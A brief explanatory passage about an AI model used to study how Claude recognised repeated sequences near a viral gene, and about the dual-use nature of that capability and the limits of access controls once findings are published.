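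Mythos 5 is also the model Anthropic's researchers used to study how Claude recognised the repeats beside the viral gene. The ability to notice something unfamiliar in a virus's DNA and connect it with scattered research is valuable for medicine, and a developer can't remove it without losing that benefit. Developers can limit who uses such a model for sensitive biology and what it will answer. Those limits don't apply to concepts that people have learned from the model and published, so researchers need to consider possible misuse before teaching them to others.
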